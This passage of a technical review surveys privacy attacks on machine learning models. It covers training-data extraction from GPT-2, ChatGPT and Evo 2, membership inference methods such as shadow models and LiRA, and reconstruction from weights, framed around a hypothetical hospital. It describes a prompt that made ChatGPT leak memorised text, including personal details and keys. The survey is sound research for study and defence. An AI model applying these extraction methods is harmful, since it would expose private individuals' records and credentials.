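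The better measures compare the model's perplexity with another estimate of how predictable the text is. One uses zlib, an ordinary compression program. Zlib compresses repetitive text easily, and low perplexity on such text is unsurprising. A passage that GPT-2 predicts well but zlib can't compress is more likely to be memorised. With web snippets as openings, 67% of the candidates picked this way were memorised. Across all combinations, the researchers confirmed 604 different training examples, including the contact details of 16 private individuals. Some of the extracted text came from a single web page.

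An attacker with more information found rarer material. Comparing GPT-2 with its smallest version, trained on the same data, revealed 13 random-looking strings such as identifiers, while the zlib ranking revealed one. All six rankings also require the model's token probabilities, which a service may not return.

The 604 examples were about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, but the attack had extracted far more than the researchers could confirm. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by attacking nine models whose training data are public, so that a computer could check every output. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of each model's output was training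 text, which included between 365,000 and 2.9 million different passages per model.

The number of extracted passages kept growing with more queries. With 500 times as much output, GPT-Neo, a six-billion-parameter model, yielded over 30 million passages. But random prompting recovered only 35% of the passages that the same model was known to complete when given their true openings.

### Production chatbots

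The same approach initially extracted much less training data from ChatGPT. When Nasr and colleagues tried it on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the chatbot, only 0.02% of the output matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text that they had assembled as a substitute for the secret training data. The figure was 0.85% for a related model without the conversational training. The researchers suspected that the chatbot had memorised just as much but that its conversational training kept it from reproducing the text. They then found a type of prompt that made the model generate text like an ordinary language model instead of a chatbot, and the rate at which it produced training text rose 150-fold.

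*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,171 training examples extracted with $200 of queries, or less than a cent each. The longest was over 4,000 characters. The earlier preprint reported over 10,000 examples for the same budget. In a check of 15,000 outputs for the preprint, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

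The $200 had hardly begun to exhaust the supply. A rule due to Good and Turing estimates the chance that the next memorised passage will be new:

$$\Pr[\text{new}] \approx \frac{\text{passages seen exactly once}}{\text{all memorised outputs so far, counting repeats}}.$$

Over 93% of the extracted strings had appeared just once, which puts the chance that the next one would be new at roughly four in five. Extrapolating from such counts gave an estimate of at least 1.5 million extractable passages of 50 tokens. The researchers think that figure is far too low. They suggest hundreds of millions, about a gigabyte of text, but this holds only if ChatGPT's output would have followed the same curve as GPT-Neo's.

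The success did not carry over evenly to other models. The same type of prompt got text from only 23 training documents out of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for $113, and it failed against GPT-4. (A second attack, which did work on GPT-4, retrains the chatbot through the provider's own service and so requires influence over the model.)

### Agreement among repeated answers

An attacker who sees no probabilities can instead look for memorised output by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree, since memorised answers should vary less than invented ones. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* on Evo 2, a model that continues DNA sequences as a language model continues text.

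The attacker has to supply the first 150 to 500 bases (the letters of DNA) of a sequence. In principle, these can come from any public source, but the researchers took them from Evo 2's own training data. They split part of that data, from plasmids and from viruses that infect bacteria, into two halves. They took the openings from one half and searched for the model's output in the other. Their attacker didn't know that the openings were training data, but did have material closely related to the target, which is more than the attackers on GPT-2 had.

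For each opening, the researchers generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 bases. They kept a group as a candidate if it had at least eight continuations and every pair agreed on 99% of the bases over at least 70% of their length. From a planned 2.7 million continuations, they got 888 candidate groups. Of these, 85 matched a stretch of at least 500 bases in the half they searched. After they removed repetitive sequences and anything that matched more than one record, 22 were left.

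Some of these 22 may not be memorisation, because related organisms share long stretches of DNA. If the attacker's half contains a near-copy of the recovered sequence, the attacker has learned little. Eleven of the 22 remained after the researchers excluded sequences with a 99% identical counterpart in that half, and four remained at a 98% threshold. Those four came from two places in the training data. But the researchers searched only a small part of what Evo 2 had trained on, so some of the 803 unmatched groups may also be memorised.

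In 17 comparable sets of runs, longer openings raised the share of candidate groups with a match from 3% with 150 bases to 15% with 300 and 24% with 500. Selecting continuations for low perplexity was counterproductive. Of the lowest-perplexity continuations from each of 27 runs, none matched and 26 were repetitive or otherwise too simple.

### What holds this attacker back

A label from a classifier with two classes carries at most one bit, and the label-only attack uses about 2,500 labels to answer one yes-or-no question about a record the attacker already has. A text generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can return up to 15.6 bits per token, or about 4,000 bits in a sample of 256 tokens. Most of those bits are unrelated to any training record, but a sample of that length can hold the full text of a letter.

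Recognising the letter as training data is harder. Carlini and colleagues could ask OpenAI whether text was in the training data, and Nasr's team had nine terabytes of text to search. But when the team checked 494 ChatGPT outputs by hand, they found 150 on the web and only 70 in their collection. An attacker who gets a plausible discharge letter out of the hospital's model has no public copy to compare it with, so the patient may be real or the model may have made up the name and the diagnosis.

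Many of the convincing passwords and access keys that a model produces are false. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, trained models on code containing real keys from five companies and then attacked them using only their output. After the researchers discarded strings in the wrong format, 2% to 24% of the remaining candidates were real, depending on the company. They also extracted a handful of keys from Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found all of them in public code on GitHub. A model is very unlikely to produce a long random key by chance, so these were probably memorised. An attacker could check whether a key is genuine by trying to use it, which Zhao and colleagues chose not to do, but could not check a diagnosis this way.

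The provider can also stop memorised text from appearing in the model's answers. Conversational training already has this effect. Given the openings of 1,000 passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorised, the chatbot completed 3.5% of them, while the related model without conversational training completed 75%. The chatbot still contained the text, and a different prompt could extract it. OpenAI has since blocked the prompt that Nasr and colleagues used, but the researchers say that the chatbot still has an underlying tendency to wander off a task. A filter that compares each answer with the training data would catch exact copies whatever the prompt. But if the hospital's filter blocks only real letters, an attacker who sees an answer cut off learns that the letter was real.

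## How much does partial knowledge of the data or the training method add?

An attacker who sends Anna's record to the hospital's classifier gets back a probability, say 97% for intensive care. The probability may be high because the model was trained on her record, or because her case is easy to predict. An attacker with similar patient data and a rough idea of the training method can train comparison models to find out which. An attacker who already knows most of Anna's details, or the opening of her discharge letter, can also use a model to guess the rest.

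### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and Shmatikov, 2016) introduced the shadow-model attack that *ML-Leaks* later simplified. The attacker chooses the shadow models' training data and therefore knows which records each model was trained on. The attack has five steps.

1. Collect records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the target's type of model and training algorithm. If the target came from a commercial training service, use the same service.
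3. Query each shadow model with the records it trained on and with an equal number of new ones. Label the answers "in" and "out".
4. Train a classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" answers from "out" answers. Shokri and colleagues trained one for each class, because a model's answers also vary with the true class.
5. Query the target with Anna's record and give the answer to the attack model.

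Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on models that Google's and Amazon's training services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, sorted into 100 types of shopper. They didn't know what kind of model either service used. With default settings and equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training set, the attack's median precision across classes was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, and it identified nearly every training record.

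The attacker can also work without real data. In one test, Shokri and colleagues knew only how often shoppers bought each product, and generated records by sampling each field separately. Overall precision against the Google model fell from 93.5% with real data to 79.5%. In another test, they started from a random record, changed some fields at a time, and kept the changes that raised the target model's confidence in a chosen class. This took about 156 queries per record and gave a precision of 89.6%, but the attack found only 53% of members. It did very badly on classes with few training records, where the target's outputs were too uncertain to guide the search.

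When the Google model sorted the same shoppers into two types instead of 100, the attack's precision fell to 50.5%, hardly better than guessing. The two-class model also overfit very little, while the 100-class model was 99.9% accurate in training and 65.9% accurate on new shoppers. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from having fewer classes, and the low precision may not carry over to the hospital's classifier, which also has two classes.

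### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack model in step 4 learns what members look like in general, so it may mistake an easy non-member for a member. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) by Carlini and colleagues makes the comparison separately for each record. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples, half of them with Anna's record and half without, and takes the probability *p* that each gives to her true label. The attacker then converts each probability to a score,

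$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on Anna and another to the rest. The attacker queries the target and compares how well the two distributions explain its score:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p_{\text{target}});\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(\phi(p_{\text{target}});\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)}.$$

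The attacker calls Anna a member if Λ exceeds a threshold. Suppose that shadow models trained without her record have an average score of 1, a probability of about 73%, and those trained with it have an average of 4, or about 98%, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target's 97% is a score of 3.5, which is about 19 times as likely if the model trained on Anna's record than if it didn't. For a patient with a more typical illness, both averages might be 3.5, and the same 97% wouldn't help the attacker determine membership.

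The attacker converts the probabilities to scores because they bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. Fitting a normal curve to the scores also lets the attacker estimate very low false-positive rates. With 256 shadow models, the attacker couldn't measure a rate of 0.1% just by counting how many non-member scores exceed the target's.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same models. One of these, by Sablayrolles and colleagues, set a separate loss threshold for each record but didn't fit distributions. The table shows the share of members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

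| Attack | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | WikiText-103 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models with an attack model | 0.3% | 1.6% | not tested |
| A loss threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 28 times as many members as the older shadow-model attack, although their average accuracies were close, at 63.8% and 59.6%.

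An attacker can use the same shadow models for every target record by training each model on a random half of their data pool. A CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so 256 of them would take about a day on one machine. An "offline" version of LiRA needs less computation. The attacker trains models only on data that excludes the target records, then checks whether each target's score is suspiciously high for a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

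### What the attacker has to get right

Carlini and colleagues tested which knowledge matters by running the attack with wrong guesses about the target model. Using shadow models with a different architecture from the target's lowered the share of members found in one CIFAR-10 model from 5% to 4%. A wrong guess about the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, made almost no difference. The most important detail of the training method was which altered copies of the pictures the target had trained on.

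In a separate test, the attack worked just as well when the attacker's records didn't overlap with the target's but came from the same source. It found fewer members when the records came from a different source. An attacker with patient records from a similar hospital could therefore do well without knowing the model's exact design, so keeping it secret would do little to protect patients.

Later attacks need fewer shadow models. In Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, the attacker compares Anna's record *x* with many random patients' records *z*:

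$$\mathrm{LR}(x,z) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)\,/\,\bar{p}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(z)\,/\,\bar{p}(z)}.$$

Here $\bar{p}$ estimates the average probability that comparable models give to a record's true label. The attacker calls Anna a member if this ratio reaches a chosen value for a large enough share of the other patients. With only one or two reference models, this attack, called RMIA, found two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes another successor, by Galichin and colleagues, which trains the shadow models partly on the target's outputs so that they resemble it more closely.

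Papers disagree about which attack is strongest when the attacker can train many reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA beats LiRA with any number of reference models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) cites evidence that LiRA still performs better with more than 128. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

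How well the target model is trained can matter more than which attack is used. Jebreel and Sánchez reproduced the original set-up on CIFAR-10, and LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With stronger measures against overfitting, it found 2.7%. When they also started from a model already trained on other pictures, it found 0.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 93.6% to 97.0% over the same steps.

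### How many accusations are right

Suppose the hospital trains another model on 1,000 patients with a rare cancer, and an attacker tests all million people in the city. The attack finds 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 100 patients, but it also flags 999 of the other 999,000 people. Only 100 of the 1,099 accusations, about 9%, are right. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}},$$

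where π is the share of members among the candidates, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

Being flagged still raises the chance that a person has this cancer from 0.1% to 9%, which might be enough for an unscrupulous insurer. For 95% of flags to be correct while finding the same 100 patients, the attacker could wrongly flag only about five people in the whole city. Narrowing down the candidates would be easier. If the attacker tests only people known to have visited the hospital's cancer clinic, and half of them are in the training set, 99% of the same attack's flags are correct.

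Attackers may also miss the false-positive rate they aim for, because they have to set the threshold using their own shadow models. In one test by Jebreel and Sánchez, a threshold meant to give a rate of 0.001% gave an average of 0.033%. When one in 100 candidates was a member, an average of 67% of the records flagged as members were correctly identified, with wide variation between target models. Repeating the attack with newly trained models flagged quite different records.

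Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They consider an attack a serious threat only if, among other things, it works on accurate models that don't overfit, and at least 95% of the candidates it identifies as members are members when a tenth of all candidates are. They also argue that membership can't reveal another attribute with certainty unless the training data cover the whole population, in which case everyone is a member and the attack is pointless. But an attacker may not need certainty, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing someone's membership in a group, such as a hospital's cancer patients, can itself violate privacy.

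### Patients who stand out

An attack that does little better than guessing on average can still expose particular people. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured this on seven medical datasets, including scans, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random subsets of patients while taking measures against overfitting. For each record, they then calculated how well a likelihood-ratio attack could distinguish models trained on that record from models trained without it.

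Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the record gives a higher score than a randomly chosen model trained without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In every dataset, the average over all records was close to 0.5, but a small group of patients had very high values. Larger models put more patients at risk. On a set of skin photographs, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest model, but one in ten did with the largest.

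If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 means a true-positive rate of about 22% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is less alarming than the AUC might suggest, but it could still be serious for a rare diagnosis.

In the emergency-department data, the share of patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most exposed 1% of records as in the data as a whole. Some patients remained exposed when the attacker knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

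Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using RMIA with one ready-made reference model. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65, but they aren't comparable with results from tests on a single dataset because members and non-members came from different datasets. In a follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), training on a patient's past records shifted the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed. The follow-up is mainly about misdiagnosis, but it suggests that an attacker might not need the exact record used in training.

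### The dispute over language models

Early tests suggested that membership inference worked against large language models, although it should be harder because they have far more training text than they can store. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles about events before a model's training cut-off as members and articles about later events as non-members. In 2024, Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could separate the two groups by dates and vocabulary without querying the model. These "blind" classifiers beat the best published attacks on eight benchmarks. When Maricato (2026) repeated the test on WikiMIA in *Leak It*, a classifier based only on which words appeared reached an AUC of 0.97.

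Duan and colleagues built a fairer benchmark, MIMIR, from the training and test portions of one text collection, the Pile. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most attacks perform close to chance on tests of this kind. That could mean a single document leaves no trace in the model, or that the attacks are too weak to find it.

Banaei and colleagues reran the official final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They compared the result with the developers' own run, which used the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

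One exposure to a new document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. This effect was real but small compared with the variation between documents. Even with the developers' run as a perfect reference, which no real attacker would have, the simplest comparison reached an AUC of 0.767 and found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best version of the attack, which set a separate threshold for each kind of text, found 31.4%. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

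An attacker who can follow a published training recipe can build a good reference model. A model trained on the same data in a different order gave 92% of the perfect reference's advantage over chance. An attacker who couldn't retrain the model could use the public checkpoint from before the final stage, but it was a much weaker reference. Training on some scientific papers also made the model better at predicting other papers it had never trained on, so a rise in a paper's probability doesn't prove that the paper was in the training data.

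Combining evidence from several documents makes detection easier. With the perfect reference, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. It needed 14 pairs with the retrained reference and 87 with the public checkpoint. Repeated exposure also helped, and the attack found most individual papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Someone trying to show that the hospital had used letters from a particular clinic would therefore have a better chance than someone asking about Anna's letter alone, but would need similar letters that the hospital had definitely not used.

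Near-copies of training records cause another kind of error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on news articles, many of which had appeared elsewhere in slightly different versions. They set LiRA's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, but LiRA labeled an article a member 99.7% of the time when the training data contained a different version of it instead. Removing versions that were at least 80% similar didn't solve the problem, because less similar ones still caused false positives.

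This matters most to a publisher who has to prove that a company copied one particular text. If the near-copy is an earlier draft of Anna's letter, the hospital did use her data, but not the document named in the accusation. If it is another patient's letter written from the same template, the hospital may not have used her data at all.

Average scores hide this variation between documents. According to Maricato, Hayes and colleagues ran strong attacks on language models in 2025 and showed that averages can also hide how an attack's result for a single text changes with the randomness of training. Even if the average is reliable and near chance, a model may still reproduce a few documents word for word.

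### Filling in a missing field

An attacker who knows all of Anna's record except her HIV status can query the classifier twice, once with "positive" filled in and once with "negative". Suppose 5% of patients like her are HIV-positive, and the attacker knows that she went into intensive care. If the model gives a 60% chance of intensive care for the positive version and 20% for the negative one, Bayes' rule gives

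$$\Pr[\text{positive} \mid \text{intensive care}] = \frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%.$$

The attacker's estimate has nearly tripled, but "negative" is still the better guess. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced this kind of attribute inference using a model that related patients' genes to the dose of a medicine they needed.

As with the guess that Anna smokes, the objection is that the calculation works just as well without her record in the training data. Shokri and colleagues point out that the link between genes and dose is a scientific fact about everyone, and that the attack was only 4% more accurate for members than for non-members. Only that difference could reflect leakage from training records.

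An attacker could try to isolate the part specific to members by running LiRA on both versions of Anna's record and choosing the one that looks more like a member. But the two versions are nearly identical, and the result from Liu and colleagues suggests that both may look like members if the model trained on either one. That result comes from tests on text and images, though, and a field that strongly affects the prediction might be easier to recover.

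Model inversion, also from Fredrikson and colleagues, tries to reconstruct a whole input instead of one field, but it produced recognisable faces only because each class was a single person. When Shokri and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where a class might be all airplanes or all frogs, the results were unrecognisable blurs. Against the hospital's classifier, it would at best produce a blend of everyone who needed intensive care.

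### Continuing from a known opening

When the model generates text, an attacker who has the opening of Anna's letter can try to extract the rest. Researchers usually measure this risk by taking 100 tokens of known training text, prompting the model with the first 50, and checking whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. The model picks the most likely token at every step, so it always gives the same continuation. Knowing the true openings helps a great deal, as the tests on GPT-Neo showed.

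The standard test can miss text that the model has clearly memorised. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, with part of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's continuation was correct except that it ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop, which the standard test counts as a failure.

A method from Hayes and colleagues measures the probability *p* that the model produces the exact text when it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. The chance of getting at least one exact copy in *n* attempts is then

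$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the *Gatsby* passage, the probability *p* of an exact copy was 14.3% per attempt, which gives a 79% chance of at least one within ten attempts. Measuring *p* takes little compute, because a single pass of the model over the opening and the true ending gives the probability of every token. The method requires the true ending, so it suits someone who holds the training data, such as a hospital auditing its own model. An attacker who has only the opening must generate continuations and guess which ones match the training data.

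The exact-match probability still leaves out near-copies. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text, the version with the ellipsis and one other near-copy had a combined probability of 36%. There are too many near-copies to check them all, so Cooper and colleagues developed a search method to estimate their total probability, and found significantly more extraction risk than exact matching had shown. How much a near-copy matters depends on the content, since a letter with a misplaced comma still reveals Anna's diagnosis but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

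Maricato tested extraction of contact details using 500 documents from the Pile that contained an email address or phone number. He prompted Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, with the text just before each address or number and generated 32 continuations. To exclude those that the model produces in any context, he repeated the test with unrelated text. For 83 documents, or 16.6%, the model produced the exact address or number after the original text but not after the unrelated text.

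The rate was 35.8% for documents containing code or similar text and 12.1% for ordinary prose. It rose with model size, from 5.6% for a model with 410 million parameters. 16 tokens of the opening were enough. Maricato notes that researchers who tested whole books also found large differences between models and between titles. But on MIMIR, the generated text added no significant information about membership beyond what a blind classifier could tell from the words.

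Some of the 83 may be guesses rather than memorisation, because a model can sometimes work out an email address from a person's name and employer in the opening. Prompting with the unrelated opening wouldn't reveal such guesses. The attacker also has to choose among up to 32 different answers, though for email addresses that may only mean sending a message to each one.

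## Does full knowledge, including the weights, reveal more than the model's answers do?

If the hospital publishes its classifier for download, an attacker can query it without limit, read every parameter, and compute how training on Anna's record would change each one. The weights determine all of the model's answers, so they reveal at least as much as the answers do. Whether they reveal more depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights help at all with inferring membership. The evidence that they help with reconstruction is stronger, and an attacker who also sees the updates during training can sometimes recover records exactly.

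### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible membership attack needs only the model's loss on the record. An attacker who knows the true label can compute that from the probabilities a query service returns. The proof rests on an assumption about training. Because training involves random choices, the same data can produce many different sets of parameters θ. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the chance of ending up with a particular θ is

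$$\Pr[\theta \mid \text{training set}] \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is a record with its label, $\ell$ is the loss, and the "temperature" *T* is higher when training is more random. Parameters that fit the training records well are more likely, and nothing else about the parameters matters.

Under this assumption, adding Anna's record *z* to the training set multiplies the probability of each θ by $\exp(-\ell(\theta,z)/T)$, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. An attacker who compares how likely the published weights are with and without Anna therefore gets

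$$\log\frac{\Pr[\theta \mid \text{with Anna}]}{\Pr[\theta \mid \text{without Anna}]} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}.$$

Here τ(*z*) is roughly the typical loss on Anna's record among models that never trained on it. The published weights enter the formula only through the loss. The attacker still has to estimate τ, and uses shadow models to do so. Jebreel and colleagues nonetheless cite this result as a reason to focus on black-box attacks, which they describe as nearly as effective as white-box ones.

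### What gradients added in experiments

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr reported experiments that suggested the opposite. For each record, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. Training pushes this gradient towards zero for training records, so a small gradient suggests that the record was a member of the training set. They trained a neural network to recognise members from the gradients and other internal values. The table gives the accuracy of their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members.

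| Target model | Answers only | Outputs of hidden layers | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas hospital stays | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Adding the outputs of the hidden layers to the model's answers barely improved the attack's accuracy, while adding the gradients improved it by between one and seven percentage points. The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 54.5% for the answers-only attack on DenseNet, which would make the gain from the gradients 20 points, but the detailed results don't support that figure.

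These attackers also knew half of the training records and could use them as examples of members. When Nasr and colleagues had the attack sort records into two groups without those examples, its accuracy on DenseNet fell to 71.2%. All of these figures are averages, so they don't show how many members the attacks could identify at a low false-positive rate.

### Where the proof breaks down

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that LiRA, which uses only the model's answers, has since overtaken the earlier white-box attacks. But they also show that the proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues doesn't apply to stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The proof assumes a distribution that suits a special training method, which adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary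 training keeps its steps fairly large, and its randomness comes from which records happen to be in each batch.

For ordinary training near a minimum of the loss, Suri and colleagues derived a different distribution. It depends on the gradients and on the Hessian *H*, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An attacker needs the parameters to compute either one. Leaving out the effect of regularisation, the resulting membership score for Anna's record is

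$$\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{1}{n}\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)\rVert^2 + 2\,\big(H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)\big)\cdot\big(H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)\big)\right].$$

The learning rate λ sets the size of each training step, the momentum μ sets how much of each step carries over into the next, and $L_0$ is the loss on all the other training records. The vector $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ estimates how far, and in which direction, Anna's record would pull the weights. The bracket combines the size of that pull with how closely its direction matches the pull of the other records. A higher score suggests that Anna's record was in the training data. The loss has a plus sign, even though members tend to have low losses, because the bracket should grow with the loss and outweigh it.

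Against small networks trained on 80,000 shopping records, this inverse-Hessian attack found 7.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 1.0%. On pictures of clothing the figures were 0.9% and 0.6%, and on handwritten digits LiRA was slightly ahead. Against a larger network trained on fewer shopping records, the new attack at first found only 0.2% of members, compared with LiRA's 9.1%. After the researchers adjusted a constant that stabilizes the Hessian inversion, it found 12.1%, but LiRA still had the higher AUC.

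The comparison also favours the white-box attacker by assuming they know all the other training records, which they need to compute $L_0$ and the Hessian. On the smaller set of shopping records, the attack found 19.1% of members when the attacker knew all the other records, 4.2% when they knew 90%, and 1.6% when they knew 80%. LiRA, which needs none of those records, found 2.8%. An attacker who knows fewer than 80% of the hospital's patients would therefore do better to ignore the weights and train shadow models.

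Suri and colleagues tried to separate the value of the weights from the value of knowing the other records. They gave those records to an attack that otherwise uses only the model's answers, and its AUC was 0.74, against 0.79 for their own attack, which also uses the weights. But LiRA reached 0.77 while knowing less, so the answers-only attack can't have made the best use of the extra records. The theory shows that the weights can help, but Suri and colleagues accept that how much is still unclear. They recommend their attack mainly to model owners, who have all the records and want to audit a model without training hundreds of others. Even for them the attack is computationally demanding, since the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries.

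### When the attacker can't imitate the training

Weights may be more useful to an attacker who doesn't know enough to train good shadow models. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, built an attack for this case on a theory about where training ends up. Suppose that a network already classifies every training record correctly and training continues in small steps. For certain kinds of network, the weights then approach a solution with the widest possible margin between each record's true class and the runner-up. At such a solution, the weights satisfy

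$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\, g_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of record *i*'s margin with respect to the weights. In other words, the weights are a weighted sum of contributions from the training records. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is positive only for records closest to the boundary between classes.

The attacker starts with a pool of candidate records, such as a regional health database, that includes the training records. Since the weights are public, the attacker can compute $g_i$ for every candidate and then solve for the coefficients. A large coefficient suggests that the model trained on that record.

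Golbari and colleagues compared their attack, ImpMIA, with LiRA on the photograph dataset CINIC-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. When the LiRA attacker knew the training settings, had data from the right source and knew what share of the candidates were members, LiRA found 7.6% of members and ImpMIA found 3.7%. LiRA also found more members when the attacker lacked any one of these advantages. When the attacker lacked all three, LiRA found 2.3% and ImpMIA found 5.3%. In these tests, access to the weights made up for knowing little about the training, but LiRA still found more members when the attacker could imitate the training well.

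### Facts about the whole training set

An attacker may care more about what makes the hospital's training data valuable than about Anna. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) had trade secrets in mind when they introduced a method for inferring properties of a training set from a model's parameters.

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the hospital trained its model mostly on women. The attacker collects other patients' records, arranges them into many training sets, half of which are mostly female, and trains a model of the hospital's type on each set. The attacker then labels each model's parameters "mostly women" or "not" and uses them to train another classifier, called a meta-classifier. Given the parameters of the hospital's model, the meta-classifier predicts which label applies.

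Ateniese and colleagues used this method to determine whether a speech recogniser had been trained only on speakers of Indian English, although the training data had no field for accent. Their meta-classifier classified the recogniser's parameters for each speech sound separately, and 91% of these entries were labelled correctly. The figure rose to 97% when they kept only the five sounds that differed most between accents. In a second test, on programs that classify internet traffic, the meta-classifier correctly labelled 96% of entries by whether the training data had included visits to Google's search engine.

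These percentages are the share of individual entries that the attacker judged correctly, not of whole models, which each contain many entries. The training sets also differed as much as possible, because either all the speakers in a set had the accent or none did. Telling a hospital with 55% women from one with 50% would probably be much harder. Both tests used only the parameters, so they don't show whether the model's answers would have been enough.

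The traffic classifiers leaked data more directly because they were support vector machines, which store some of their training records in the model and compare new inputs with them. If the hospital published a model of this kind, anyone who opened the file could read some patients' records without any attack.

### Recovering one missing record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, carried out the attack in which the attacker knows every training record but one. For simple models such as logistic regression, the missing record follows from school algebra. Let $p_i$ be the model's predicted probability for record *i*, $y_i$ the true label (0 or 1), and $r_i = p_i - y_i$ the error. If training has found the exact minimum of the loss, all the gradients add up to zero. Without regularisation, this gives two equations, one for the weights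 and one for the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every score:

$$\sum_{\text{known}} r_i x_i + r x = 0, \qquad \sum_{\text{known}} r_i + r = 0.$$

Anna's input *x* and error *r* are the only unknowns. Solving the second equation for *r* and substituting it into the first gives

$$x = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} r_i x_i}{\sum_{\text{known}} r_i}.$$

The attacker recovers Anna's record exactly, whether or not the model overfits. Keeping the weights secret would not help if the service returned exact probabilities. In logistic regression, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*) is a linear function of the input, so an attacker can work out all the weights with one more query than the record has fields.

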